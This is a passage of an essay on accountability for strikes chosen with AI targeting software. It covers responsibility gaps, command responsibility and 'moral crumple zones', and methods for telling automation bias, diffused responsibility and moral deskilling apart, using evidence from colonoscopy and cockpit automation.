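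5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

The argument works only if the machine is independent enough to escape human control but not enough like a person to deserve blame. Most targeting software is not that independent because a person approves each strike, so the third step often fails. It may also fail for a weapon that selects its own targets, if the commander had good reason to expect the mistake. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes confuses homes with command posts and still sends it into a city should answer for that choice. Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for everything that follows.

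Oimann and Salatino think this leaves something out. They distinguish the commander's responsibility for using a machine from responsibility for what it then does, which he may not fully bear. If a human pilot murders prisoners, we blame the pilot for murder and perhaps the commander for poor supervision. If a machine kills the prisoners, we can still blame the commander for poor supervision, but no one has committed murder.

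They also describe a reply by Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who deny that any blame is missing in such a case. We would blame someone more if a human had done it, but that does not tell us how much blame is appropriate when no human did. This seems right to me about blame in general, because a landslide can kill as many people as a bomber without leaving any blame unassigned. It is less comforting if the army chose the machine because nobody would have to answer for what it did.

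The first step is also open to question. The Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* notes that the law of armed conflict (LOAC) already tolerates some civilian deaths, and that investigations of combat incidents often fail to establish who was responsible. If wars between humans can be just despite this, the occasional lack of someone to blame is not enough by itself to rule out a weapon. A weapon that made such cases far more common would be harder to defend.

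Oimann (2023) sorts the wider debate by whether writers think responsibility gaps exist, whether the gaps are a new problem, and whether they can be solved. An investigator has an easier task, because she only needs to know whether there is someone to blame for one particular harm.

### Many hands

With today's software, responsibility is usually hard to assign because many people were involved, rather than because nobody was. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) predicts that errors by autonomous weapons will come from a series of linked human and machine mistakes. In the case of the house, a developer might have trained the software on old data, an analyst might have filed the report about the family where it did not appear on the officer's main screen, and the commander might have demanded 50 approvals a day. The family might have lived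 if any one of them had acted differently.

This is what Thompson called the problem of many hands. He thought investigators should ask what each official did, what they knew or should have known, and whether they acted freely, rather than simply blame whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. An official can deserve blame even for a small contribution.

Investigators should also distinguish a failure of record-keeping from a responsibility gap. If the analyst's name is missing from the file, somebody may well be to blame, but the investigators cannot find out who. There is a responsibility gap only if they know what everyone did and still find nobody they could fairly blame.

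### The moral crumple zone

An inquiry can also blame someone too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organization.

The invented officer could easily be blamed unfairly. Her name is on the approval, and the log shows that she took fifteen seconds. If her commander had ordered everyone to work at that speed, blaming her would protect him. The organization would appear to have no responsibility gap, but only because it had blamed the wrong person.

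The public may not always blame the nearest human. Oimann and Salatino cite research in which people blamed humans who monitored an AI less than members of all-human teams. They also describe a study in which Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States a version of Sparrow's example. Participants blamed a commander who sent an autonomous weapon at least as much as one who sent a human pilot, but less than they blamed the human pilot. They were also quite willing to hold the machine responsible. However, Elish is mainly concerned with organizations, which have their own reasons for blaming an operator, so a survey of people with nothing at stake doesn't show how an army's inquiry would assign blame.

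### Whether the commander should answer

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that makes military leaders answer for their subordinates' war crimes, even crimes the leaders did not order. According to Oimann and Salatino, it generally applies when a commander has actual control over the subordinates, knows or has reason to know of their crimes, and fails to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Several writers hope to close responsibility gaps by treating an autonomous weapon as a kind of subordinate.

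The analogy is imperfect, because a machine cannot commit a crime in the ordinary sense and a commander cannot punish it. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the current theory, which rests on foreseeable violations by subordinates, will have to shift. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* adapting both this theory and accessory liability, the law on people who help others commit crimes. Commanders who use decision-support systems face a more familiar version of the problem. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, they already have to exercise command responsibility for AI target recommendations they did not produce.

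"Reason to know" is probably the most useful part of the doctrine for an investigator. A commander who receives monthly reports that the software mistakes homes for command posts has reason to know that it will make more such mistakes. If nobody collects figures on these mistakes, it may be fair to ask why the commander did not demand them.

The case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita shows what can happen when a court is careless about these conditions. Japanese troops under his command committed atrocities in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, and an American military commission sentenced him to death. The prosecution presented no evidence that he had ordered the crimes or known about them, and he said that broken communications had left him unable to control his troops. Two Supreme Court justices dissented. Whether he could be held responsible depended on his control and knowledge, regardless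 of whether he felt responsible. As Oimann and Salatino point out, the case is controversial because it is so doubtful that he had the necessary control and knowledge.

Oimann and Salatino blur this distinction earlier in the same article. They describe a 2018 experiment in which both the people who ordered shocks and those who delivered them on command had a weaker sense of agency than people who acted on their own. They conclude that the "true responsibility gap" lies in hierarchy. By the definitions used here, the weaker sense of agency is felt diffusion, and both the commander and the subordinate could still be to blame. They later say more clearly that we shouldn't excuse commanders merely because they don't feel responsible.

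They also warn that commanders might delegate to machines to escape punishment. This fear is reasonable, since people in experiments already use machines to make dishonesty easier. A court could reduce the temptation by holding commanders accountable for the choice to delegate.

### Whether the organization should answer

Sometimes no single commander had enough control or knowledge, but the organization did. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposes a form of collective responsibility for AI failures to address both responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands. A headquarters can choose its software, set the pace of work and learn from its mistakes, even if no one person in it does all three. It can also pay compensation, apologize and change its procedures.

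Holding the organization responsible gives the victims' relatives someone to turn to. It does not close a responsibility gap as defined here, because an organization is not a person. It may also let guilty individuals escape blame, which was one of Thompson's objections. If officers learn that the headquarters will take the blame for every bad strike, they may feel less responsible themselves. Investigators should therefore look for responsible individuals first, and treat collective responsibility as an addition to their findings.

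### The records test

Many armies will be able to show who approved each strike, but a signature doesn't prove that the signer felt responsible or could have refused. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) warns that confidence scores and procedural checks can become "a kind of moral car wash" for leaders, who come to see violence as technically authorized and not as their own. Investigators should check whether each signer had the authority, the underlying evidence and the time to refuse.

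Signature rates can overstate accountability. Suppose a unit approved 200 strikes in a month, and 190 of the approvals (95%) were signed. Investigators then examine each file and find that only 60 signers, or 30% of the 200, had all three. The other 130 had signed for decisions they had too little control over.

The investigators must check all three conditions together for each approval. Suppose they reported only that the signer had authority in 160 of the 190 cases, the evidence in 140 and enough time in 120. The signer could then have had all three in as few as 40 cases or as many as 120, depending on how much the failures overlapped.

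They also need to see how the unit worked in practice:

- **Authority.** An officer may be free to refuse on paper, while her commander overrules nine refusals out of ten.
- **Evidence.** She needs access to the sources behind the nomination, including the report about the family, and not only a confidence score.
- **Time.** The log should show long enough to read the file, and she must not have had several other nominations waiting for her at once.

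In some of the 130 cases, someone other than the signer can be held responsible. Suppose that in 110 of them the signer lacked time because a commander had ordered staff to clear every nomination within 20 seconds, knowing that the files took several minutes to read. The commander had the control and knowledge that the signers lacked, so he could fairly be held responsible for the wrongful approvals among them. For the remaining 20 cases and the ten unsigned approvals, investigators would have to look for others who designed the process, withheld evidence or failed to keep records. A case is a responsibility gap only if the strike did harm and investigators find nobody who can fairly be held responsible for it.

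The test identifies whom it could be fair to blame if a strike turns out to have been wrongful. It does not establish that the 60 signers who could have refused are guilty of anything, since many of their strikes may have been justified. It also does not measure how responsible any of them felt. Investigators would have to ask them, preferably before they learn that an inquiry has begun.

### When the feeling changes the decision

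People who treat diffusion of responsibility as a problem of attribution are thinking of the responsibility gap, which investigators usually look for after a harm, when they are deciding whom to blame. Diffusion of felt responsibility can do damage earlier, as Darley and Latané's bystander experiments showed. Caspar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who passed on orders to hurt someone were more obedient than those who gave the orders or carried them out.

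Feeling less responsible does not always change what people do. In the robot experiment, felt responsibility differed by about 11 points between commanding a robot and commanding a person, but people ordered almost exactly the same number of shocks in both cases. Thirteen of the 48 participants also said they had deliberately disobeyed some of the orders they were supposed to pass on, ten of them by sparing the victim. A low responsibility rating is therefore a reason to look at an officer's decisions, but it does not show that those decisions have become worse.

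A responsibility gap can also affect decisions beforehand, if people know about it. An officer who expects that nobody will have to answer for a bad strike may take less care in approving it, even if she would feel fully responsible afterwards. Investigators should look for both diffusion of responsibility and responsibility gaps while a unit is working. They can compare what officers approve alone with what they approve jointly, and check whether those who sign can refuse.

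## Checking whether moral judgment has declined over time

An officer may have the authority, evidence and time to refuse a strike, and feel fully responsible for it, yet fail to see that she should refuse. If she would have seen it three years ago, before the software arrived, she may have lost moral skill. To find out, investigators need to know how well she judged then, how well she judges now without the software, and how much her judgment would have changed if the software had never arrived.

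### The removal test

Suppose a headquarters is about to receive targeting software. Investigators first give its officers a set of old target files, some of which contain a clear reason to refuse the strike, such as a report that a family has moved in. The officers refuse 80% of the strikes they should refuse. Two years later, the investigators switch off the software, give the same officers new files of similar difficulty, and find that they refuse 65%. Over the same period, a second headquarters that never received the software falls from 80% to 73%, perhaps because the war has been hard on both. The software probably accounts for about eight of the fifteen points the first headquarters lost.

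Without the first measurement, the investigators would know that the officers miss 35% of the strikes they should refuse, but not whether the officers had ever done better. Without the second headquarters, they would attribute the effects of the war to the software. If they left the software running, they could not tell lost skill from automation bias.

Targeting software usually gathers information as well as recommending strikes, so officers tested without it may judge badly only because they know less. Investigators should give them the same facts in a plain file and enough time to read it, since anyone would look unskilled if she had to read a full file in the fifteen seconds she used to spend on a nomination. The officers' distance from the target and the number of colleagues who share the decision should be the same in both measurements.

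An officer who thinks the exercise doesn't count may skim the files, in which case the investigators would be measuring her motivation rather than her judgment. To encourage effort, they could ask her to explain each decision to a senior officer afterwards, provided they also asked for this in the tests before the software arrived.

### Veterans and newcomers

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) discusses deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling in trainee doctors. Mis-skilling means learning a flawed version of a skill and taking it for the real thing. The paper is conceptual and reports no new data, but the three problems need different comparisons.

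| Suspected problem | Whom to test | Whom to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Officers who chose targets by hand before the software arrived | The same officers before it arrived, and equally experienced officers who still work by hand |
| Never-skilling | Officers who have only ever worked with the software | Officers with the same length of service who learned without it |
| Mis-skilling | Anyone who has used the software | People who have not used it, on files that the software gets wrong and files that it gets right |

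Comparing today's newcomers with today's veterans is not enough for any of these, because newcomers generally judge worse than veterans whether or not they have software.

A unit's average can also mislead. Suppose veterans refuse 85% of the strikes they should refuse and newcomers refuse 65%. If newcomers replace half the members of an all-veteran unit, its average falls from 85% to 75% even though nobody has lost any skill. The newcomers' progress is what needs to be compared. If those who train by hand reach 85% after two years, while those who train with the software are still at 70%, the software has probably held back their learning.

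This comparison is possible only while some newcomers still learn without the software. An army that wants to detect never-skilling therefore has to test at least one group of these recruits before every training course adopts the software, or keep one course that teaches the work by hand.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can deskill experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines video of the bowel for growths called polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that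 the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The AI was off during all these procedures, so the endoscopists could not have been deferring to its advice. But the study had no comparison group. Sánchez points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. Budzyń and two of his colleagues accepted much of this in their published reply to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) and other critiques. They called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials with proper control conditions.

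van de Sande and colleagues separate automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might examine each video frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole surface of the bowel. This is a fair warning against testing only the skill that the machine has replaced. Still, the Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas when they worked alone, so any improvement elsewhere did not make up for the loss on that measure.

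A Norwegian trial came closer to a full removal test. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The trial measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which is less well validated than measuring how often they found adenomas.

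| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists, all experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norwegian endoscopists, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian endoscopists, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced group's figure rose to 36.3%, but its patients in the last phase were older, among other differences, and the increase almost disappeared in the statistical model.

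The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian endoscopists includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were also still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once endoscopists stop using AI, which would fit both results, but they did not observe such a decline and recovery.

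The trial is also a weak test of whether veterans lose skill. AI did not raise the experienced group's detection rate even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been reluctant to use it. People who pay little attention to a machine keep practising the skill themselves. An army might likewise find no deskilling among veterans who had ignored their software, and wrongly conclude that the software was harmless to everyone.

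The trial did not compare the inexperienced group with similar trainees who never had AI. On average, these endoscopists did their last-phase procedures about 17 months after their first-phase ones. Trainees might be expected to improve over that time, so a level result could mean that AI had held them back. It could also mean that they had already learned most of what they were going to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. All the participants had done at least 100 before the trial began, so the trial could not detect never-skilling in people who use AI from their first day.

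Pedersen and colleagues also classed six of the 13 individuals as deskilled. This is weak evidence, because two of the six did only 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and finding one more or one fewer polyp would have changed their rates by several percentage points.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady during the three years after AI was introduced, and that endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because people may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

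Budzyń and his colleagues also warn that trials can make AI look more helpful than it is. In many trials, the same doctors work with AI on some patients and without it on others. If using AI has already weakened their unaided skill, the comparison overstates its benefit. An army could be misled in the same way if it switched its software off for a week and saw decisions get worse. It might conclude that the software improves judgment, even though its officers had judged as well before they ever used it as they did with it.

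### What airline pilots kept

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists have, and evidence suggests that some of their skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

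The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows how to steer, they left their course in only one of 48 assignments. Only two of the 16 said they practised flying that way at least sometimes. They kept to their assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat less well than with full automation, but the differences were not significant.

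The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position, deciding what came next, and recognizing a failed instrument. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. None of them had recently practised this kind of navigation. To test whether they could recognize instrument failures, the researchers secretly disabled the usual warnings.

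This matches a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained until proficient and then did not fly for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of a flight deteriorated. Haslbeck and Hoermann, however, reported in 2016 that automation had eroded airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills.

Casner and colleagues had no measurements from before their pilots started using automation, and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without it. All 16 remembered getting considerable training in conventional navigation, so they had probably once been better at it, but nobody knows by how much.

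The pilots' attention may have mattered as well. They reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time without it. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also did worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. If so, whether supervising a machine is poor practice, as Vallor claims, would depend on how people supervise it. But pilots with weaker skills may also find it harder to follow the automation and stop trying, which would explain the same result.

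### Errors learned from the machine

Someone who judges badly after the machine is gone may have learned its mistakes instead of losing her skill. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided which colour was more common. For some of them, a supposed AI labelled each image as positive or negative. It was right about every type of image except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always labelled wrongly.

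In one experiment, 98 people did the task first with the AI and then without it, and 99 did it in the opposite order. The table compares how the two groups did without the AI.

| Image (dark/light cells) | The AI's advice | Errors by people who had just used the AI | Errors by people who had not yet used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60 | Always wrong | 33% | 7% |
| 60/40 | Always right | 1% | 4% |
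| 30/70 | Always right | 5% | 0% |
| 50/50 | None, since nobody saw these with the AI | No right answer, but 74% chose the AI's usual error | No right answer, but 53% chose it |

The 60/40 images are the most useful comparison because they are about as hard as the 40/60 ones. People who had used the AI made slightly fewer mistakes on the 60/40 images. If they had become worse at telling the colours apart, they would have made more mistakes on both. They could evidently still see the difference, but had learned to draw the line between positive and negative in the wrong place, and they applied the same line to images the AI had never labelled.

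Vicente and Matute consider another explanation, that people who have relied on an AI need some time to take control again. If so, errors should have declined as people got used to working alone, but in this experiment they did not decline significantly over 40 images. But in an earlier experiment, the error rate on the 40/60 images fell from 35% with the AI to 18% without it, compared with 5% for people who had never had the AI. Both explanations may therefore be partly right.

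Participants started the unaided part straight after the aided one, so the experiments cannot show whether the error would have lasted until the next day. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that biased advice can influence people "in the long term". The task also had a simple rule that everyone knew, and most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. Practice beforehand did not protect people from those mistakes. Those who began without the AI got 37% of the 40/60 images wrong once they had it, the same share as those who began with it.

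To tell whether officers in a targeting unit have learned errors from the software or lost skill, investigators need a record of what the software gets wrong. Suppose it ignores any report more than a day old. The invented figures below show how often officers working without the software might miss a reason to refuse a strike.

| Reason to refuse | Before the software | Two years later, if they learned its error | Two years later, if they lost skill |
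|---|---|---|---|
| A two-day-old report that a family has moved in | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| A report from this morning that a family has moved in | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| A clinic next door | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Errors that officers have learned from the software match its own errors, while a general loss of skill should produce errors on all kinds of files. The two patterns will rarely be this distinct in practice, because files that are difficult for people are often difficult for software too. Officers whose skill has declined may therefore do worst on the files that the software gets wrong. To account for this, investigators should include equally difficult files that the software gets right, as Vicente and Matute did with the 60/40 images. If two units use different software, investigators could also check whether each unit's errors match those of its own system.

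The test fails when the software doesn't account for civilians. A program that only classifies buildings as command posts or not gives no weight to the family inside, the clinic next door or anyone else. An officer who has learned to consider only the program's criteria will miss the same reasons as one who has lost her moral skill. Investigators could then tell an officer what the program leaves out and test her again. If she immediately starts to notice families and clinics, she had learned a bad rule but still had the skill. If she looks for them but can't tell which ones matter, she has probably lost the skill or never had it.

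### Why polyps and altitudes are not enough

Evidence about endoscopists and pilots makes moral deskilling more plausible, but moral skill differs from their skills in ways that could make it either more or less likely to fade.

Moral judgment may last longer than skill at colonoscopy because people also practise it away from work. Officers deal with fairness, promises and other people's suffering every day. If Hovd is right that military virtue is mostly ordinary virtue, this practice may be enough to maintain their moral judgment. It is less likely to maintain the narrower skill of weighing an attack on a command post against harm to the family next door, which officers hardly practise outside work.

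Another difference is that officers often don't find out whether their judgment about a strike was right. A pilot soon finds out that he is at the wrong altitude, and a laboratory can confirm that a polyp was an adenoma. Without such feedback, moral skill is harder to acquire and a decline in it is harder to notice. An officer whose judgment was poor before the software arrived also has less skill to lose.

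Some moral knowledge may be difficult to test. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, argue that people who repeatedly make the same kind of decision acquire practical wisdom from borderline cases, exceptions and conflicts, and that nobody can fully turn this knowledge into rules. A test of only clear cases would miss a decline in it. But borderline cases often have no agreed answer, so investigators can't simply mark responses right or wrong. They could instead record which considerations an officer mentions and check whether she treats similar cases alike.

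Motives also matter more in moral judgment than in technical skill. Aristotle observed that someone who makes a mistake on purpose is a better craftsman than someone who makes it by accident, but that the opposite is true of practical wisdom. A pilot who deliberately flies at the wrong altitude still knows how to fly, but we would hesitate to say that an officer who knowingly approves a wrongful strike has excellent moral judgment, even if she could list every reason against it. Using Vallor's distinction between skill and virtue, investigators could say that this officer has kept her skill, but a test that measured only skill would leave out much of what people fear losing.

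The pilots' experience with instrument failures is probably the closest parallel. The officer in the invented case had to notice, without an alarm, that something in the file was wrong. If noticing a moral problem is more like noticing an instrument failure than like steering, it may be one of the first abilities to fade.

### What tests of moral judgment miss

James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s to measure moral reasoning. In the original version, people read short stories, including one about a man who considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. For each story, they say what the character should do, then rank a list of considerations by importance. People who prioritize general moral principles score higher than those who prioritize rules and authority. In Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, people rate arguments for and against their own opinion, and the ratings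 are used to measure whether they can recognize a good argument on the side they reject.

Both tests begin by telling people there is a moral problem. Rest thought that moral behaviour also requires noticing the problem, caring enough about it to put it first, and following through. He did not claim that his test measured these. An officer could do well on the story about the drug and still never open the report about the family. She could also do badly on the drug story and be good at her job, since an officer who carefully applies the laws of war may rank rules above general principles.

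A test for targeting staff should therefore hide the moral problem among ordinary details. Investigators could put the report about the family on the fourth page of a file and ask the officer what she would want to know before deciding. They could also have someone play an impatient commander to see whether she acts on what she notices. This takes far longer than a questionnaire. Officers will also become suspicious after the first few files, so investigators should include plenty with nothing wrong in them.

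Asking officers whether their judgment has declined is not enough, because someone who no longer notices certain reasons does not know that she is missing them. Tsim and colleagues describe a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students dealing with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. Yet the research on AI that Žnidarič and colleagues reviewed relies overwhelmingly on self-reports. Most papers in their full review, which also covers older technology, tested people only once, so they cannot show a decline.

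Research on soldiers has much the same limitation. The cadets who worked with robot advisers for three months were not tested on moral judgment until the end. The editorial *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) lists skill decay and a shift of responsibility as separate risks of autonomous systems, but the four studies it introduces address other questions. None of them tests the same people's judgment before and after a period of use. To find out whether moral advice from an AI weakens judgment, researchers would have to give people such advice for months, then compare their unaided judgments with those of people who had received none.

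### Other reasons for a decline

Even a well-measured decline may have nothing to do with software. Armies tend to introduce new systems during wars, when much else is changing.

Combat stress could also explain a decline in moral judgment. When the US Army surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, those who had seen more combat were more likely to report mistreating civilians. They reported on their own behaviour at one point in time, so the survey does not show that combat caused the mistreatment or that they had lost any skill. Still, investigators should compare officers who have been through similar fighting. Testing them again after leave would also help to rule out exhaustion.

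A change in the rules of engagement can look like a change in judgment. Suppose a commander used to allow strikes that would probably kill up to two civilians and now allows up to ten. Officers will approve more strikes and will look less careful in their records. To tell the two apart, investigators can ask officers to judge the same files under both sets of rules. Officers who apply the old limit correctly still have the skill, although they may eventually stop understanding the reason for that limit.

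Turnover can make a unit look more hardened, or more careful if, for example, the army removes officers after bad strikes. So besides following individuals, investigators should find and test those who left.

The units that receive the software first may differ from the rest, because commanders will probably send it to the busiest headquarters, where judgment might have declined even without it. If the army has to introduce the software in stages, it could choose the order by lottery, so that the units still waiting serve as a fair comparison.

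### Whether practice brings the skill back

How quickly people improve with practice helps to show whether they lost a moral skill or never learned it. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. A veteran who has lost some moral skill should therefore improve faster with practice than a newcomer. If two officers start at the same low score and one reaches 80% after a week while the other takes six months, the first was probably out of practice and the second was probably learning for the first time.

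There is little evidence on how long recovery takes. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling fades after the AI is gone, but they reported detection rates for the last phase as a whole. If the endoscopists did badly for the first few weeks and then recovered, the average might not show it. Aviation regulators assume that some skills fade faster than others. According to Casner and colleagues, US pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months before flying on instruments, which demands more thought.

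Practice without correction may not help someone who has learned the machine's errors. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people who had used the AI kept making its mistake throughout the unaided part. An officer who has learned to ignore old reports could practise for months and only get faster at ignoring them. If she improves as soon as someone points out the error, she had learned a bad rule, but if she improves within a day or two without correction, she may only have needed time to get used to working alone.

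Investigators should test officers several times after removing the software, for example on the first day, after a week and after a month, and record how much practice and correction they had in between. A deficit that appears on the first day and disappears within a week hardly counts as deskilling. It can still be dangerous, because a unit whose software fails during a battle has to rely on its officers' judgment that same day.

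## Designing a study that separates the four, with worked numbers

An officer may at once defer to her software, care less about people she sees as rows in a table, feel that colleagues share responsibility for her decisions, and have lost some of her skill at moral judgment. A single study could estimate how much each of these adds to her mistakes. The study below and its results are invented to show what investigators could conclude from such numbers, not to predict what they would find.

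### The design

Investigators randomly assign 45 of 90 officers to work with targeting software for a year, while the other 45 do the same work by hand. At the start and after twelve months, all 90 judge recorded cases from past operations. The investigators use only cases on which a panel of experts, judging independently, agreed. The experts approved the strike in half of these cases and rejected it in the other half. The main outcome is the wrongful-approval rate, which is the share of the rejected strikes that the officers approve.

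In the basic condition, an officer works alone and unaided, with the full file and enough time to read it. Each of the other conditions changes one thing.

| Condition | What changes | Wrongful approvals at the start | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | 10% | – |
| Wrong advice | The software recommends a strike that she should refuse | 30% | 20 points |
| Symbols | She gets the same information, but people appear only as symbols | 14% | 4 points |
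| Four approvers | Three colleagues also sign the approval | 16% | 6 points |

The 20 points are evidence of automation bias only if the officers had good reason not to follow the software. Suppose the software is right 60% of the time and the investigators tell the officers so. If the officers are right 90% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, they would be right in about six of every seven disagreements with it, so they should rarely change their minds.

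The 4 points are the effect of seeing people as symbols, which is only one kind of moral distance. To measure physical remoteness, the investigators would need another condition. In the condition with four approvers, the officer knows that only her refusal can stop the strike, and the investigators ask how responsible she feels. If she feels as responsible as when she works alone, something other than a diffused sense of responsibility probably explains the 6 points.

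Each file should appear in different conditions for different officers, so that one condition doesn't get all the difficult files. The unaided files should come before those with advice, because people can keep making a machine's errors after they stop receiving its advice. Vicente and Matute also found that people made more errors on the second five wrong recommendations than on the first five. In that experiment, they gave everyone the cases in the same order, which kept such changes comparable between groups.

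The officers need practice with the test before the first measurement. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people from a university look for mines in sonar images. Their accuracy without help rose from 70% in the first block to 84% in a later one. If officers improved this much by getting used to the test, the improvement could hide a loss of skill. The hand-working group would reveal this problem, but it is better to avoid it through practice beforehand.

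The files also need to be hard enough. In the Belgian pilot study, cadets playing drone operators chose the option with the lowest expected losses about 99% of the time in the easy trials, compared with 84% in the morally difficult ones. The level of machine help had no significant effect on how often they attacked. Salatino and colleagues suspect that the cadets could work out the expected losses too easily for the help to make a difference.

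### The lasting effect

After twelve months, the investigators switch off the software and give everyone new files. The officers who used it now approve 19% of the strikes they should refuse, and those who worked by hand approve 11%. Both groups started at 10%, so the rate rose by nine percentage points in the software group and by one point in the other. The estimated lasting effect of working with the software is the difference, eight points.

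This is not yet an estimate of moral deskilling, because after a year with the software, officers may also have learned what errors it makes, got used to thinking of people as symbols, or become more willing to approve strikes of every kind.

### Discrimination and threshold

To check the last possibility, the investigators also need to know how often officers approve the strikes they should approve. An officer who approves more wrongful strikes may have become worse at telling them from permissible ones, which is a loss of discrimination. Or she may still tell them apart but need less convincing to approve any strike, which is a laxer threshold.

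Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. In this model, each file gives the officer an impression of how justified the strike is, and she approves if that impression is strong enough. Her impressions vary, so some wrongful strikes will seem justified to her and some permissible ones won't. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

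d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of permissible strikes that she approves, and F is the share of wrongful strikes that she approves. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between her average impressions of the two kinds of strike. It is zero if she can't tell them apart, and higher the better she can. The second, c, is the position of her threshold. It is zero if she favours neither answer and negative if she leans towards approval.

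At the start, officers approve 90% of permissible strikes and 10% of wrongful ones, so d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56 and c is 0. A year later, a wrongful-approval rate of 19% could fit either of two patterns.

| | Permissible strikes approved | Wrongful strikes approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Pattern A | 96% | 19% | 2.63 | −0.44 |
| Pattern B | 81% | 19% | 1.76 | 0 |

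In pattern A, officers tell the two kinds of strike apart about as well as before but approve more readily. Pattern B is better evidence of lost skill, because the officers' threshold hasn't changed but they have become worse at telling the two kinds apart, so they also refuse more strikes that they should approve.

Confusing the two could lead a commander to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually the inspectors have become less willing to report a fault. Remedies for that would fail if they had instead become less able to see one.

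Real results may fall between the two patterns. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024), 79 US soldiers decided whether to shoot virtual figures, using only camouflage to tell friend from enemy. They shot at 11% to 12% of the friendly figures when the camouflage was clear, and at 27% to 29% when the researchers blended the two camouflage patterns to make them harder to recognize. Discrimination fell and the threshold became laxer. Discrimination and threshold can also vary together from person to person. They were strongly related in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, a study of reactions to news of mass violence, so the researchers controlled for one when they analysed the other.

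### When the formulas mislead

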